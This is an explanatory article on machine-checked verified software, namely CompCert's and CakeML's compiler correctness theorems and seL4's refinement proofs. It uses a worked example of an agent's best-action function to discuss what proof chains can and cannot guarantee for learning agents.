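# End-to-end verified software (CompCert, CakeML, seL4) and how far its proofs could reach into a learning agent

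## What a proof chain is, and what an agent's code consists of

End-to-end verified software has a machine-checked mathematical proof that the code a processor runs behaves as a specification requires. A specification is a mathematical statement of what a program should do. The earliest proofs of this kind covered tiny programs. According to the manual of CompCert, a compiler that translates C into assembly code, the first appeared in 1967 and covered the compilation of arithmetic expressions, and researchers redid it on a computer in 1972. Verified systems of practical size came decades later. Besides CompCert, the two best known are CakeML, a compiler for a functional language of the ML family, and seL4, an operating-system microkernel (the small core that runs with full control of the hardware).

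CompCert, CakeML and seL4 are each verified by a proof chain, a series of machine-checked theorems that each relate one description of the system to the next, more concrete one. Together, these theorems compose into a single theorem relating the specification to the code. How far such a chain could reach into a learning agent, a program that chooses actions and improves with experience, depends on which theorems it contains and what they assume.

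### Behaviours and refinement

A proof about a program needs a more exact account of what the program does than a reference manual written in English gives. This account is called a semantics, a mathematical definition of how programs in a language, or instructions of a processor, behave. It is usually a relation between each program and its possible behaviours, and its designers must choose what counts as a behaviour. The CompCert developers include the program's input and output operations and whether and how it ends, but not its running time or memory use, so a program that gives the right answer an hour late still satisfies a theorem about these behaviours.

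Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, define refinement, the relation that holds a chain together, in terms of such behaviours. Program C refines program A if the behaviours of C are a subset of the behaviours of A:

beh(C) ⊆ beh(A)

The relation is a subset rather than an equality because an abstract description may leave open choices that the concrete program has to settle. If C refines B and B refines A, then beh(C) ⊆ beh(B) ⊆ beh(A), so C refines A. For seL4, Klein and colleagues prove that a detailed design refines the abstract specification and that the C code refines the design. It follows immediately that the C code refines the abstract specification.

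A proof chain lets people reason at the top level, where reasoning is easiest. If every behaviour of A meets some standard, every behaviour of C meets it too.

### A worked example: choosing the best action

Suppose an agent has n possible actions and holds a number for each, its action value, which estimates how well things will go if the agent takes that action. A function has to return the position of the best one. Call the list q and the result r. The specification, for n > 0, is

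0 ≤ r < n, and q[i] ≤ q[r] for every i with 0 ≤ i < n.

Finding the largest element of an array is a common exercise in program verification. Filliâtre's *Find the maximal element in an array* attaches the same two conditions to a program in the verification language Why3, and Marché's *FoVeOOS'11 Competition* attaches them to a C function. Both programs search inward from the two ends of the array. A left-to-right scan meets the same specification and is simpler to follow.

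Below the specification stands a functional program, one that computes values without changing any memory:

```
best q     = scan q 1 0
scan q i b = if i = length q     then b
             else if q[i] > q[b] then scan q (i+1) i
             else                     scan q (i+1) b
```

The proof that `best` meets the specification is by induction on the calls of `scan`. At every call, b is the position of a largest value among the first i elements. This is true at the first call, when i is 1 and b is 0, and each call preserves it. When i reaches the length of the list, b is the position of a largest value in the whole list, as the specification requires. For the list 2, 5, 5, the specification allows the answers 1 and 2 (counting from 0), while `best` returns only 1. Because {1} is a subset of {1, 2}, `best` refines the specification on this list.

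Next comes a loop in C:

```
int best(const int *q, int n) {
  int b = 0;
  for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    if (q[i] > q[b]) b = i;
  return b;
}
```

Proofs about C code must account for memory, fixed-size integers, and undefined behaviour, which covers actions the language gives no meaning to, such as reading outside an array. The theorem therefore needs a precondition that n is positive and q points to n readable integers. Given this, the proof must show that every read falls inside the array, that `i++` never overflows (because i is below n at that point), and that the result equals what the functional program returns. *Verif_sumarray*, a Software Foundations textbook chapter on proving C programs correct, divides the work on an array loop in the same way, into a functional model, a specification of the function's interface, and a proof of the function body.

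In machine code, the variables have become registers and the array has become an address with offsets. The compiler's theorem covers this link: if the C program never runs into undefined behaviour, then whatever the machine code does is something the C program could have done. The proof about the C loop therefore has to establish that the reads stay in bounds, or the compiler's theorem does not apply. Both theorems must also use the same semantics of C. In *On Mechanized Semantics for Verified Compilation*, an interview by Kamburjan (2024), Sandrine Blazy, who worked on CompCert, cites the Verified Software Toolchain as a case where they do. Its rules for C programs use CompCert's own semantics, so a property proved of the C source still holds of the compiled code.

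The joined theorem covers only the machine code and the specification. Given a list of values in memory, the code returns the position of a maximal one. The theorem does not establish that the values are any good. If a badly trained network gives "accelerate" the highest value at a red light, `best` returns "accelerate" and every theorem in the chain remains true. Klein and colleagues make the general point that a functional correctness proof "does not show that the right system was implemented".

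Even this toy example has two smaller limits. Agents usually store action values as floating-point numbers, which include a special value, NaN ("not a number"), that makes every ordering comparison false. If q[0] is NaN, the loop returns 0 and the specification fails. A floating-point version therefore needs a further precondition that rules out NaN, and somebody has to prove that the code producing the values meets it. The second limit is that refinement does not guarantee confidentiality. A program that broke the tie between positions 1 and 2 by looking at one bit of a password would still refine the specification, but it would leak the bit. Refinement preserves properties of single runs, whereas confidentiality depends on how runs compare with each other. Klein and colleagues met this problem with seL4, and rewrote the abstract specification to leave no such choices open before they proved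 confidentiality.

### Simulation, proof assistants and what remains trusted

The standard way to prove refinement is by simulation, because real programs can run for an unbounded number of steps and their behaviours can't all be listed. A simulation proof matches each step of one program with steps of the other while keeping their states related. It requires choosing a relation R between concrete and abstract states and showing that R holds at the start. It also requires showing that whenever R relates s to σ and the concrete program can step from s to s′, the abstract program can step from σ to some σ′ such that R relates s′ to σ′. Induction then extends the result to runs of any length. In the example, R relates the C program at the head of its loop, with variables i and b, to the functional program at the call `scan q i b`, and each iteration of the loop matches one call.

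Compiler proofs often work in the opposite direction, matching each step of the source program with steps of the compiled one. By itself, this shows that the compiled code can do whatever the source does, not that it does only what the source allows. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, in which CompCert's project leader Leroy describes its proof, explains that this is enough when both languages are deterministic. Each program then has exactly one behaviour, so either property implies the other, and the first is generally much easier to prove.

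The hard part is choosing R. Leroy requires a C variable to equal the contents of its register only while the program may still read the variable's value. Requiring every variable to match at all times would be too strong. In the compiled loop, for example, nothing reads i after the loop ends, so the compiler may put something else in its register.

People write these proofs in a proof assistant, software that lets them build a proof step by step and verifies it with a small checker. The main ones are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and Lean. A mistake in the large, complicated part of the assistant that helps find proofs can't get an invalid proof accepted, as long as the checker is correct. The first seL4 proof ran to over 200,000 lines, more than any member of the team could keep in mind, so work on this scale would not be feasible without such tools.

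The trusted computing base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must still be correct. Leroy lists four items for CompCert as it then stood: the semantics of the source language and of assembly code; the unproved parts of the compiler, such as the parser, assembler and linker; the tools that turned the compiler's Coq code into a running program; and Coq itself. He worries least about Coq and considers the semantics the most delicate, since only expert review and testing can show that a formal definition of C agrees with the C that programmers use.

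Extending a proof chain removes the descriptions in the middle from the list of things that must be trusted. Klein and colleagues note that their semantics of C was no longer critical to correctness after they had linked seL4's C code to its binary. If the semantics had contained an error, either the proof of the lower link would have failed or the error would have cancelled out between the two links. The list still includes the specification at the top, the model of the processor at the bottom, the proof checker, and any code and hardware the chain leaves out.

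### Three ways to obtain a link

A team can prove a compiler correct once, for all programs. The theorem for a compiler Comp is that, for every source program S and every output C, if Comp(S) succeeds with output C, then C preserves the meaning of S. The compiler may also stop and report an error. Leroy observes that a compiler that always fails is verified by this definition, although useless, so testing is still needed to check whether a verified compiler handles the programs people care about.

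Translation validation leaves the translator unproved and uses a separate program, the validator, to compare S with C after each run and accept or reject the result. The validator will sometimes reject a correct translation, because no program can decide in every case whether two others behave alike. If someone proves the validator correct, it and the unproved compiler together give a guarantee as strong as a verified compiler's. Blazy, in Kamburjan's interview, says that the property is often much simpler to prove for one known program than for all programs, though the check must then run at every compilation. Certificate checking extends this approach to other computations. Unverified code finds an answer along with evidence for it, and only the checker of the evidence needs a proof. CompCert assigns variables to registers this way, since a good assignment is hard to find and a clash is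 easy to detect. The method would gain nothing for `best`, because checking that a proposed position holds a maximal value takes one pass through the list, as does finding it.

The remaining option is to generate the code together with its proof. The seL4 developers wrote a small tool that takes a description of how several fields share one machine word and produces the C code to read and write them, along with Isabelle proofs that the code is correct. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues extend the idea to larger components such as file systems. Programmers write these components in a functional language, and a tool produces both the C code and the proof. For Klein and colleagues, the main benefit of the proof is that people can then reason about the functional program and ignore the C.

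### Counting the effort

Proof effort is usually measured in person-years, each being one person working full time for a year, and the figures for a single project can differ by a factor of two or more. For seL4, Klein and colleagues report 2.2 person-years to design and write the kernel and about 20 to prove it correct. Of the 20, 9 went into general tools and frameworks and 11 into proofs specific to the kernel. They expected a similar kernel to need only 6, given the tools. Including exploratory work and abandoned models brings the total to around 25. Any of these proof figures could reasonably be given as the effort for seL4, so a comparison between projects means little without knowing what each figure includes.

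The number of lines of proof per line of code also depends on what is counted. Leroy reports that the early CompCert took 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years. The proof makes up 76% of those lines, the compiler's algorithms 14% and the semantics 10%. That is about five lines of proof per line of compiler, or six if the semantics counts as proof. The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of C, and its first proof has about 20 lines for each of them. The later total of over 600,000 lines of proof would raise the ratio to about 60, but it includes security theorems and proofs about software outside the kernel.

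In the later work, Klein and colleagues found that effort on seL4 rose in proportion to the length of the proofs, and that the length of a proof rose with roughly the square of the size of the statement being proved. They are cautious about combining the two results, which come from different parts of the project. A wider study of Isabelle proofs found the quadratic pattern in only about 50 of some 200 developments, though software verification was the best represented field among those 50. If the pattern does hold for software, a specification twice as large takes about four times as much effort to prove, which is discouraging for anything as big as an agent.

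### The parts of a learning agent

The parts of an agent's software differ greatly in what one could prove about them. Planning code computes which action to take from a model of the world and a goal; `best` is typically its last step. Inference code computes predictions or beliefs, either by running a trained network forward or by updating probabilities on evidence, and in many agents it supplies the action values. Training code sets the learned weights, which are the numbers in the network that no person wrote to a specification. All of these parts depend on the operating system, the compiler and the hardware.

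Proofs about some components can be useful even if the others have none. Klein and colleagues describe an autonomous helicopter, Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, whose engineers used seL4 to separate critical functions such as flight planning from untrusted software in a Linux virtual machine. Hired attackers with full control of the Linux side could not break out of it. This isolation limits what a faulty component can access, but it does not improve the component's output. If that output is a list of action values, the planner will still act on it.

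To be at the top of a proof chain, a piece of software needs a specification that someone can write down and others would accept, and proofs linking that specification to each description below it. `best` has both. For a planner, one can at least state the aim, which is to choose an action that is optimal in a given model. The natural specification for inference code is the mathematical function that the network's weights define, though a proof would also have to deal with floating-point rounding. A theorem could show that training code performs its update rule correctly, but it would leave open which weights the training produces. It is hard to see what the specification for the weights themselves would be, beyond particular properties that someone thinks to ask for. Which of these parts could be at the top of a chain like those of CompCert, CakeML and seL4, and how much work would that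 take?

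## CompCert: a C compiler proved to preserve meaning

CompCert translates C into assembly code for PowerPC, ARM, x86 and RISC-V processors. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at Inria, a French research institute, wrote most of it as functions in Coq and proved those functions correct there. CompCert covers the step from the C loop to assembly in the chain from the specification of `best` to machine code.

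### The theorem and its conditions

The input and output operations in a program's behaviour form a trace, a list of events in order. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, defines an event as a call to an external function, such as an operating-system routine, together with the values the program passed and the value it got back. Accesses to volatile variables, through which C programs control hardware devices, count as events too. A program can then behave in three ways:

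- converges(t, n): it produces the trace t and ends normally with exit code n.
- diverges(T): it runs forever and produces the trace T, which may be infinite or empty.
- goeswrong(t): it produces the trace t and then reaches an operation to which the semantics gives no meaning.

`best` calls no external function, so it adds nothing to the trace by itself. Its result becomes observable when the surrounding program uses it, for example by passing it to an external function `act` that drives a motor. For the list 2, 5, 5, the trace would then contain the event `act(1 ↦ 0)`, where 1 is the chosen position and 0 is the value `act` returns.

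Write S ⇓ B if the program S can execute with behaviour B, and call S safe if it has no going-wrong behaviour. The theorem is that, for every source program S and every output C,

if Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

The theorem applies only if the compiler produces code instead of reporting an error and the source program S is free of undefined behaviour. CompCert's current manual words the conclusion slightly differently, saying that the behaviour of the compiled code C "improves on one of the allowed observable behaviors of S". S may have several allowed behaviours because the C language leaves some evaluation orders open, and the compiler picks one. The manual says "improves" because a compiler may remove errors. If S divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled code continues where S would have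 gone wrong.

The theorem requires more of the compiler than preserving a program's specification. In Leroy's example, a program's specification is to print a prime number. A compiler that turned a program printing 7 into one printing 11 would preserve the specification but violate the theorem. This strictness is useful because nobody has to redo the compiler proof when an application's specification changes.

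The safety condition matters most for memory. CompCert models memory as separate blocks with fixed bounds, and a pointer as a block together with an offset into it. A read outside a block's bounds fails, and the semantics defines no next step for the program. Suppose a caller passes `best` an array of three values but sets n to 4. In its last iteration the loop reads q[3], the source program gets stuck, and its behaviour is goeswrong(t). Because the program is not safe, the theorem does not cover what the compiled code does next.

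On a real processor the read will usually succeed, because the hardware controls access by whole memory pages and a block may occupy only part of a page, as Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) point out in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. The loop then gets whatever number lies next to the array. If that number is larger than the other three, `best` returns 3, the position of an action that does not exist. The theorem also requires the whole program to be safe. If the agent's logging code reads out of bounds, the theorem no longer covers the planner from that point on, even if the planner itself has no fault.

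CompCert's semantics defines some behavior that the C standard leaves undefined, such as signed integer overflow. An overflow in `i++` could therefore make the answer wrong, but the theorem would still apply. In other respects the semantics is less realistic than the standard. It assumes unlimited memory, so the theorem does not cover an agent that exhausts the stack of a small controller, even if its source code is safe. It also keeps a program's functions in a separate, read-only memory. This model covers an agent that updates its learned weights as it runs, because weights are ordinary data, but not one that writes new machine code for itself.

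Because a trace contains no timing, an attacker who measures running time may learn things that the theorem does not protect. Blazy's slides *Verified compilation* (2024) describe a variant, CT-CompCert, with an additional theorem for programs whose branch outcomes and memory access addresses do not depend on secret values. An observer who sees these outcomes and addresses can't distinguish two runs of such a program that differ only in secret values, and the theorem shows that the compiler preserves this property. Preservation needed its own proof because the property compares two runs.

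### From C to assembly in small steps

According to CompCert's manual, the compiler has 15 passes, which go through eight intermediate languages. Blazy's slides list 18 passes and ten languages, including the source and target.

| Language | What the step into it does |
|---|---|
| CompCert C | Starting point: C after preprocessing, parsing and type-checking |
| Clight | Takes side effects out of expressions and fixes the order of evaluation |
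| C#minor | Replaces operations that depend on types with explicit ones, such as integer or floating-point addition |
| Cminor | Puts variables whose address the program uses on the stack |
| CminorSel | Selects instructions that the target processor offers |
| RTL (register transfer language) | Turns statements into a graph of simple instructions |
| LTL | Assigns variables to registers or stack slots |
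| Linear | Lays the graph out as a list with labels and jumps |
| Mach | Fixes the layout of each function's stack frame |
| Asm | Produces assembly instructions |

Optimisations such as constant propagation work mostly on RTL. A conventional compiler would use fewer languages, but Leroy's team found it more convenient for the proofs to treat each small variation as a separate language.

In Cminor, the loop in `best` looks roughly like this:

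```
best(q, n) {
  b = 0;
  i = 1;
  block { loop {
    if (i >= n) exit(0);
    if (int32[q + i*4] > int32[q + b*4]) b = i;
    i = i + 1;
  } }
  return b;
}
```

The `for` loop has become an infinite loop inside a block, and `exit(0)` leaves the block, as `break` would in C. The array accesses have become reads of 32-bit integers at computed addresses. Two languages further down, in RTL, the function is a graph whose nodes each hold one instruction and the numbers of the nodes that may follow:

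```
1: b = 0                 → 2
2: i = 1                 → 3
3: if i < n              → 4, else 9
4: x = int32[q + i*4]    → 5
5: y = int32[q + b*4]    → 6
6: if x > y              → 7, else 8
7: b = i                 → 8
8: i = i + 1             → 3
9: return b
```

This is simplified, since some processors need separate instructions to compute the addresses. Comparing two array elements takes one step in Cminor, whose semantics evaluates a whole expression at once, but three steps in RTL, at nodes 4, 5 and 6. A proof about these passes therefore can't simply pair steps one to one.

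### Register allocation: an unproved search and a proved check

RTL programs can use any number of variables, but processors have a few dozen registers at most. Register allocation gives each variable a location, either a register or a slot on the stack. Two variables may share a location if the program never needs both values at the same time.

As Leroy describes it, the pass starts at the end of the function and computes which variables are live at each node, meaning that the program may still read their current values. Just before node 9, only b is live. Just before node 6, all of q, n, b, i, x and y are live, because the program is about to compare x with y and may need the other four in the next iteration. The pass then builds a graph with an edge between any two variables that must not share a location. In `best` all six variables are live at once, so every pair has an edge and the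 function needs six locations.

Choosing locations amounts to colouring the nodes of the graph so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. The problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and compilers rely on heuristics. CompCert's heuristic was ordinary OCaml code without any proof. After each run, a checker written and proved correct in Coq examines the result. If φ(r) is the location of variable r, the checker tests that

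- φ(r) ≠ φ(r′) whenever r and r′ have an edge between them,
- φ(r) is not a particular hardware register that r must avoid, and
- φ(r) is of the right kind, integer or floating-point, for r.

Suppose a bug in the heuristic put i and x in the same register, so that the load at node 4 overwrote the loop counter with an action value. The checker would find an edge between i and x with the same location at both ends, and compilation would stop with an error. A bug in the heuristic can therefore make CompCert fail or produce slow code, but it can't make the compiler silently produce wrong code. The proof must show that the graph contains every edge it needs, but not that the set of live variables is as small as possible, because extra variables only waste registers. In 2013, version 2.0 replaced the allocator with one that also relies on checking results afterwards.

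### A pass that removes steps

The simulation proof for register allocation pairs each step of the original program with exactly one step of the new one. Other passes delete steps. For example, branch tunnelling, which runs after register allocation, makes jumps skip instructions that do nothing.

If the loop began with an unused line, `int d = q[i];`, register allocation would replace the load with a no-op because nothing reads `d`. The no-op would be a new node, 3a, between nodes 3 and 4. Tunnelling would make node 3 lead straight to 4, so the program would take one fewer step in each iteration.

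To prove that this preserves behaviour, one relates the states of the two programs. Let D(l) be the first node at or after l that is not a no-op, so that D(3a) = 4 and D(l) = l at every other node. A state S₁ of the original program at node l is related to a state S₂ of the tunnelled program, written S₁ ~ S₂, if S₂ is at node D(l) and both have the same contents in registers and memory. Initial states must be related, and related final states must have the same exit code. The remaining obligation concerns single steps. Whenever S₁ ~ S₂ and the original program steps from S₁ to S₁′ with events t, one of these must hold:

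1. The tunnelled program can step from S₂ to some S₂′ with the same events t, and S₁′ ~ S₂′.
2. t is empty, S₁′ ~ S₂, and |S₁′| < |S₁|.

Here |S| is a measure, a number assigned to each state. For tunnelling it can be the number of no-ops between the current node and the next real instruction. When the original program goes from node 3 to 3a, the tunnelled one goes from 3 to 4. Since D(3a) = 4, the new states are related and condition 1 holds. When the original program goes from 3a to 4, the tunnelled one stays at 4. The states are still related and the measure drops from 1 to 0, so condition 2 holds. All other instructions do the same thing in both programs and fall under condition 1.

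Without the measure, the proof would allow the tunnelled program to stand still forever while the original took infinitely many silent steps. For example, the C statement `for (;;);` compiles to a no-op that leads back to itself. A pass that deleted this no-op could leave the new program stuck in a single state that is related to every state of the original. Every step of the original would have a match, but the original would run forever and the new program would not. The measure is a natural number that must decrease whenever the original takes a silent step and the new program stands still. It can't decrease forever, so the new program must eventually take a step. For a no-op that leads to itself, the measure would have to be smaller than itself, which is impossible, so the pass has to leave a jump in place. Control software is usually meant to run until someone switches it off, so a theorem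 that covered only terminating runs would be of little use for it.

Passes that insert steps, such as moves between registers and the stack, use a variant of condition 1 that allows one or more steps in the new program. Leroy proves that, under each variant, every behaviour of the original program that does not go wrong is still a behaviour of the new program after the whole pass.

The proofs of all passes end in this same statement, so they compose as refinements do. The proofs of two neighbouring passes may use different relations and measures, but they must use the same semantics for the intermediate language between them. The whole compiler reports an error if any pass does.

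The chained result is that C can do whatever S does. The theorem needs the converse, that S can do whatever C does, which follows because the assembly language is deterministic. That argument also assumes that the environment's replies depend only on the program's earlier outputs. The theorem still covers an agent in unpredictable surroundings, because it holds for every such environment, and any sequence of sensor readings that might arrive belongs to one of them.

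### What remains trusted, and which faults people have found

Monniaux and Boulmé, who helped write a version of CompCert for the Kalray KVX processor, examined the trusted computing base of the official releases and two derived versions. For each part, they considered what an error would do and searched the development history for past errors.

The front end reads the C text and builds the program to which the theorem applies. The parser and type-checker now have proofs, but preprocessing and elaboration, which simplifies the program and adds types, do not. An error in either, or in the formal semantics of C, means that the proved passes faithfully compile a program other than the one the programmer wrote. In one such case, a declaration created a four-byte array t and, on the same line, an array s of the size of t. CompCert used the size of an older, three-byte variable also called t, and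 made s too small. Such faults still appear. The February 2026 release notes for *CompCert 3.17*, from AbsInt, the German company that sells and supports CompCert, list a fix to how elaboration converts the case values of `switch` statements.

If the model of assembly is wrong, the passes may produce code that is correct in the model but wrong on the processor. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.5* (2019) corrected two such errors, one in how the model treated register 0 on PowerPC and one in how floating-point comparisons set a flag on x86. In both cases the generated code happened to be correct, but the developers had proved it against the wrong specification. Monniaux and Boulmé report more worrying errors on ARM and RISC-V, where the model omitted some registers that certain instructions overwrite. CompCert never kept lasting data in those registers, so it generated no wrong code. If someone had added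 a common optimisation for functions that call no others, the compiler would have generated wrong code for some of them, and every proof would still have succeeded.

Coq has had about one critical bug a year, a number of them in its kernel, the small checker that every proof must pass. Such a bug could let someone prove a false theorem, but Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that anyone would do so by accident and not notice. Coq extracts the proved functions into OCaml code, which the ordinary OCaml compiler then compiles. An error in either the extractor or the OCaml compiler could make the compiler that people run differ from the one in the proof. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no extraction bug that caused CompCert to produce wrong code, but they note that the extractor has had little testing because few other large projects use it.

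Checkers catch wrong answers from the external algorithms, such as the register allocator, but these algorithms also bring a subtler risk. A Coq function always returns the same result for the same argument, whereas an OCaml function can keep a hidden counter and return something different each time. Monniaux and Boulmé show a small program that calls such a function twice and compares the results. The results can be proved equal in Coq, but they differ when the extracted program runs. An external algorithm that behaves this way could in principle drive CompCert into a case that the proof had ruled out, though Monniaux and Boulmé found no instance of this.

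Most of the faults were in the last stage of the compiler, in unproved OCaml code that expands compound instructions and prints assembly as text. Some fused multiply-add instructions, which compute a·b + c in one operation, were printed with their arguments in the wrong order. The KVX version printed "and" instead of "nand". On four architectures, the code for copying a block of memory tested incorrectly for overlapping registers, and the assembler and linker gave no warning. These faults went unnoticed because programs seldom trigger them. They would probably not have affected `best`, which uses loads, comparisons and jumps. The inner loop of a neural network is more likely to be affected, because a programmer might well call fused multiply-add there by hand, and CompCert used the faulty instructions only for such calls.

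CompCert relies on an external assembler and linker to turn its printed assembly code into an executable, and an error in either would corrupt a correct program. Monniaux and Boulmé report no such case, and in several instances the assembler caught a mistake by CompCert, such as an address offset too large for the instruction. For some processors, AbsInt sells Valex, which compares the final executable with CompCert's assembly code. A program also relies on libraries and on code from other compilers, and CompCert makes assumptions about these, for example that a request for memory never fails. An optimisation could use this assumption to remove a programmer's check for failure, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does.

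They found no fault in the verified parts, but they advise testing the last stage systematically and comparing the assembly model with real processors. They consider this more urgent than removing the extractor from the trusted base, the project researchers favour most.

### Random testing

The best-known independent evidence comes from Csmith, a program by Xuejun Yang and colleagues that generates random C programs. Testers compile each program with different compilers, run the results and compare the outputs. Correct compilers may disagree about a program with undefined behaviour, so the test is only informative for programs without it, which are also the programs that CompCert's theorem covers. CompCert's manual quotes their 2011 results. In two and a half years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested had at some point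 both crashed and silently produced wrong code on valid programs.

Early versions of CompCert also had faults, but according to Monniaux and Boulmé these were in the specifications and the parts without proofs. One was an oversized address offset on PowerPC, which the assembler rejected. By early 2011 Yang and colleagues had spent about six CPU-years testing the development version with Csmith, and it was the only compiler they tested in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. They found bugs in the middle of every other compiler, where most optimisation happens, but found none there in CompCert.

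Csmith's tests can't cover all programs, but their results don't depend on any assumption in the proof. The tests run real executables, so they exercise the model of assembly, the printer and the assembler along with the verified passes. The clean result applies to the compiler as it stood in 2011. Developers of the KVX version later found the "nand" fault by testing their own code with random programs.

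### Effort

Leroy reported in 2009 that CompCert, then a compiler from a subset of C to PowerPC, had taken 42,000 lines of Coq and 3 person-years. Each pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines, and most intermediate languages needed 300 to 600 lines of semantics. Another 10,000 lines covered what all passes share, such as machine arithmetic and the memory model. In the talk *Verifying a compiler*, Leroy (2011) gave totals of 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. People usually give figures of about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years for the later compiler.

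CompCert's news page lists how the compiler grew in the meantime. In 2010 its developers added side effects within expressions, a new memory model and an x86 version. In 2012 they added a full formalisation of floating-point arithmetic and function inlining. The new register allocator and 64-bit integers followed in 2013, the verified parser in 2014 and the verified type-checker in 2015. The figures work out at roughly 14,000, 12,500 and 17,000 lines per person-year, so the effort per line changed little, and the larger total mainly reflects a larger compiler. Some of the increase may also come from different counting methods, since Leroy's 42,000 lines leave out comments and blank lines.

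Neither total includes the work of persuading a regulator. AbsInt recently qualified CompCert for aircraft software with guidance from Airbus, and CompCert's developers call that work "a huge effort".

### CompCert in 2025 and 2026

CompCert 3.16, released in September 2025, improved the optimisation of 64-bit integer arithmetic and added support for code that can run at any memory address. Version 3.17 followed in February 2026 and mainly fixed minor bugs. About 90% of the compiler's algorithms now have proofs, including all the optimisations. Preprocessing, elaboration, assembling and linking still have none. Preprocessing lacks a mathematical specification, so it is hard even to state a theorem about it.

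CompCert has been in industrial use for years, including in control software for emergency power generators. Its aircraft qualification came at the beginning of 2026, for a computer in the ATR 42 and 72 airliners. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers must show that the executable still has the properties of the source code, often by testing the executable. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), they can now rely on the compiler for part of this, so a proof about the source can replace some of the tests. AbsInt is CompCert's vendor, but the use it describes follows directly from the theorem.

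Researchers also build on CompCert's semantics and proofs. Blazy's slides list about a dozen such projects, including a verified just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program runs, and extensions for numerical and probabilistic programs. Code compiled by CompCert generally runs about twice as fast as unoptimised code from GCC, the standard free C compiler, and about 10% slower than code compiled at GCC's first optimisation level. The gap is wider for matrix computations, which make up most of the computation in running a neural network, because CompCert does not yet optimise loops.

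## CakeML: a compiler that compiled itself inside the prover

CompCert's developers proved its passes correct in Coq, but the compiler that people run is built with Coq's extractor and the OCaml compiler, and its output goes through an ordinary assembler. None of these three programs has been proved correct. CakeML replaces trust in all three with theorems. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, dates the project to around 2012, when he and Scott Owens objected that users of proof assistants commonly proved functions correct and then had the proof assistant print them as Standard ML, OCaml or Haskell code, without any theorem that the code behaved like the functions.

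CakeML is both a programming language and its compiler. The language is a large subset of Standard ML, a functional language, and has pattern matching, exceptions, mutable arrays and integers of any size. Its developers defined the language's semantics in the proof assistant HOL4 and wrote the compiler there too, as a function that takes a program's text and returns machine code for a chosen processor as a list of bytes.

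### The theorem and its allowance for running out of memory

Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, give the top theorem for the current design. In simplified form, for every program text S, machine code C and machine state m,

if compile(S) = Success(C) and installed(C, m), then beh(m) ⊆ beh(S) ∪ early(beh(S)).

Here installed(C, m) means that C is loaded in the memory of m, ready to run, and that its environment meets the compiler's assumptions. The set early(B) contains every run that follows some behaviour in B up to a point and then stops with an out-of-memory error.

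Unlike CompCert's theorem, this one doesn't require S to be free of undefined behaviour. The compiler checks types first, and its developers proved that a well-typed program never reaches an undefined operation. In the C version of `best`, a caller could say that an array of three values had four. This can't happen in CakeML, where lists and arrays carry their own lengths. The developers also proved that the parser and type checker reject a program only if it breaks the rules of the language. The only other reason compilation can fail is a jump too long for the processor's instruction format, which didn't happen with any of the benchmark programs.

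CakeML's theorem allows the compiled program to stop early because the language's semantics puts no limit on the size of lists or integers, while real machines have finite memory. An agent that has called `act` a thousand times may stop before the next call, but its first thousand calls will match the source program. CompCert's semantics assumes unlimited memory, so its theorem no longer applies once the stack overflows, whereas CakeML's theorem still applies and guarantees that the program won't continue with corrupted data.

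Tan and colleagues point out that a compiler whose output always ran out of memory immediately would also satisfy the theorem, and that only experiments show that CakeML is not like this. Their 16 benchmark programs ran with the default 1,000 MB heap (the memory that holds a program's data structures), but three ran out of memory with a 10 MB heap.

A controller that stops may be as dangerous as one that goes wrong. Myreen calls the allowance for stopping when memory runs out an "irritating get-out clause". The developers later added a space cost semantics, which defines how much memory a CakeML program needs, and proved it sound with respect to the compiler. A proof in this semantics that a program stays within its memory limit removes the allowance for that program. Each program needs its own proof, and an agent that runs indefinitely would need a proof that its data never outgrows the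 limit.

### Producing code and its proof together

Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, distinguishes two ways to represent a program in a proof assistant. One is an ordinary function in the logic, which is easy to reason about. The other is a syntax tree, a data structure that holds the text of a program and gets its meaning from the semantics of a programming language. The syntax tree is closer to a real program, but proofs about it take much more work. Proof-producing synthesis connects the two representations with a tool called the translator, which takes a function in the logic, builds CakeML code for it and proves a theorem relating them.

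For `best`, it is convenient to walk through the list once and remember the largest value so far, m, along with its position b. In the logic of HOL4 this gives:

```
best (x::xs)       = scan xs 1 0 x
scan []      i b m = b
scan (x::xs) i b m = if x > m then scan xs (i+1) i x
                     else scan xs (i+1) b m
```

The notation x::xs stands for a list with first element x and remainder xs. Apart from the names of variables, the CakeML code would look like this:

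```
fun scan ys i b m =
  case ys of
    []    => b
  | x::xs => if x > m then scan xs (i+1) i x
             else scan xs (i+1) b m;
fun best q = case q of x::xs => scan xs 1 0 x;
```

The two look alike, but `best` in the logic maps mathematical lists to numbers, while the CakeML code is data that produces CakeML values when run. The translator compares them using refinement invariants, which relate mathematical objects to the values that represent them. IntTy n v holds if the CakeML value v represents the integer n, and ListTy IntTy q v holds if v represents the list of integers q. NumTy does the same for natural numbers.

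Kumar works through the resulting theorem for `map`, a function that applies another function to every element of a list. The theorem for `best` would have the same form. Running the declarations succeeds and binds the name `best` to a function value c, and for every non-empty list q and every value v,

if ListTy IntTy q v, then applying c to v terminates with a value w such that NumTy (best q) w.

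The translator builds this theorem up from the smallest expressions. It has a theorem that the code `x > m` evaluates to the right truth value, and it combines this with theorems about the two branches to prove one about the whole `if`. For the recursive calls, it uses an induction principle that follows the definition of `scan`. HOL4's kernel checks every step, so a bug in the translator can make it fail but not produce a false theorem.

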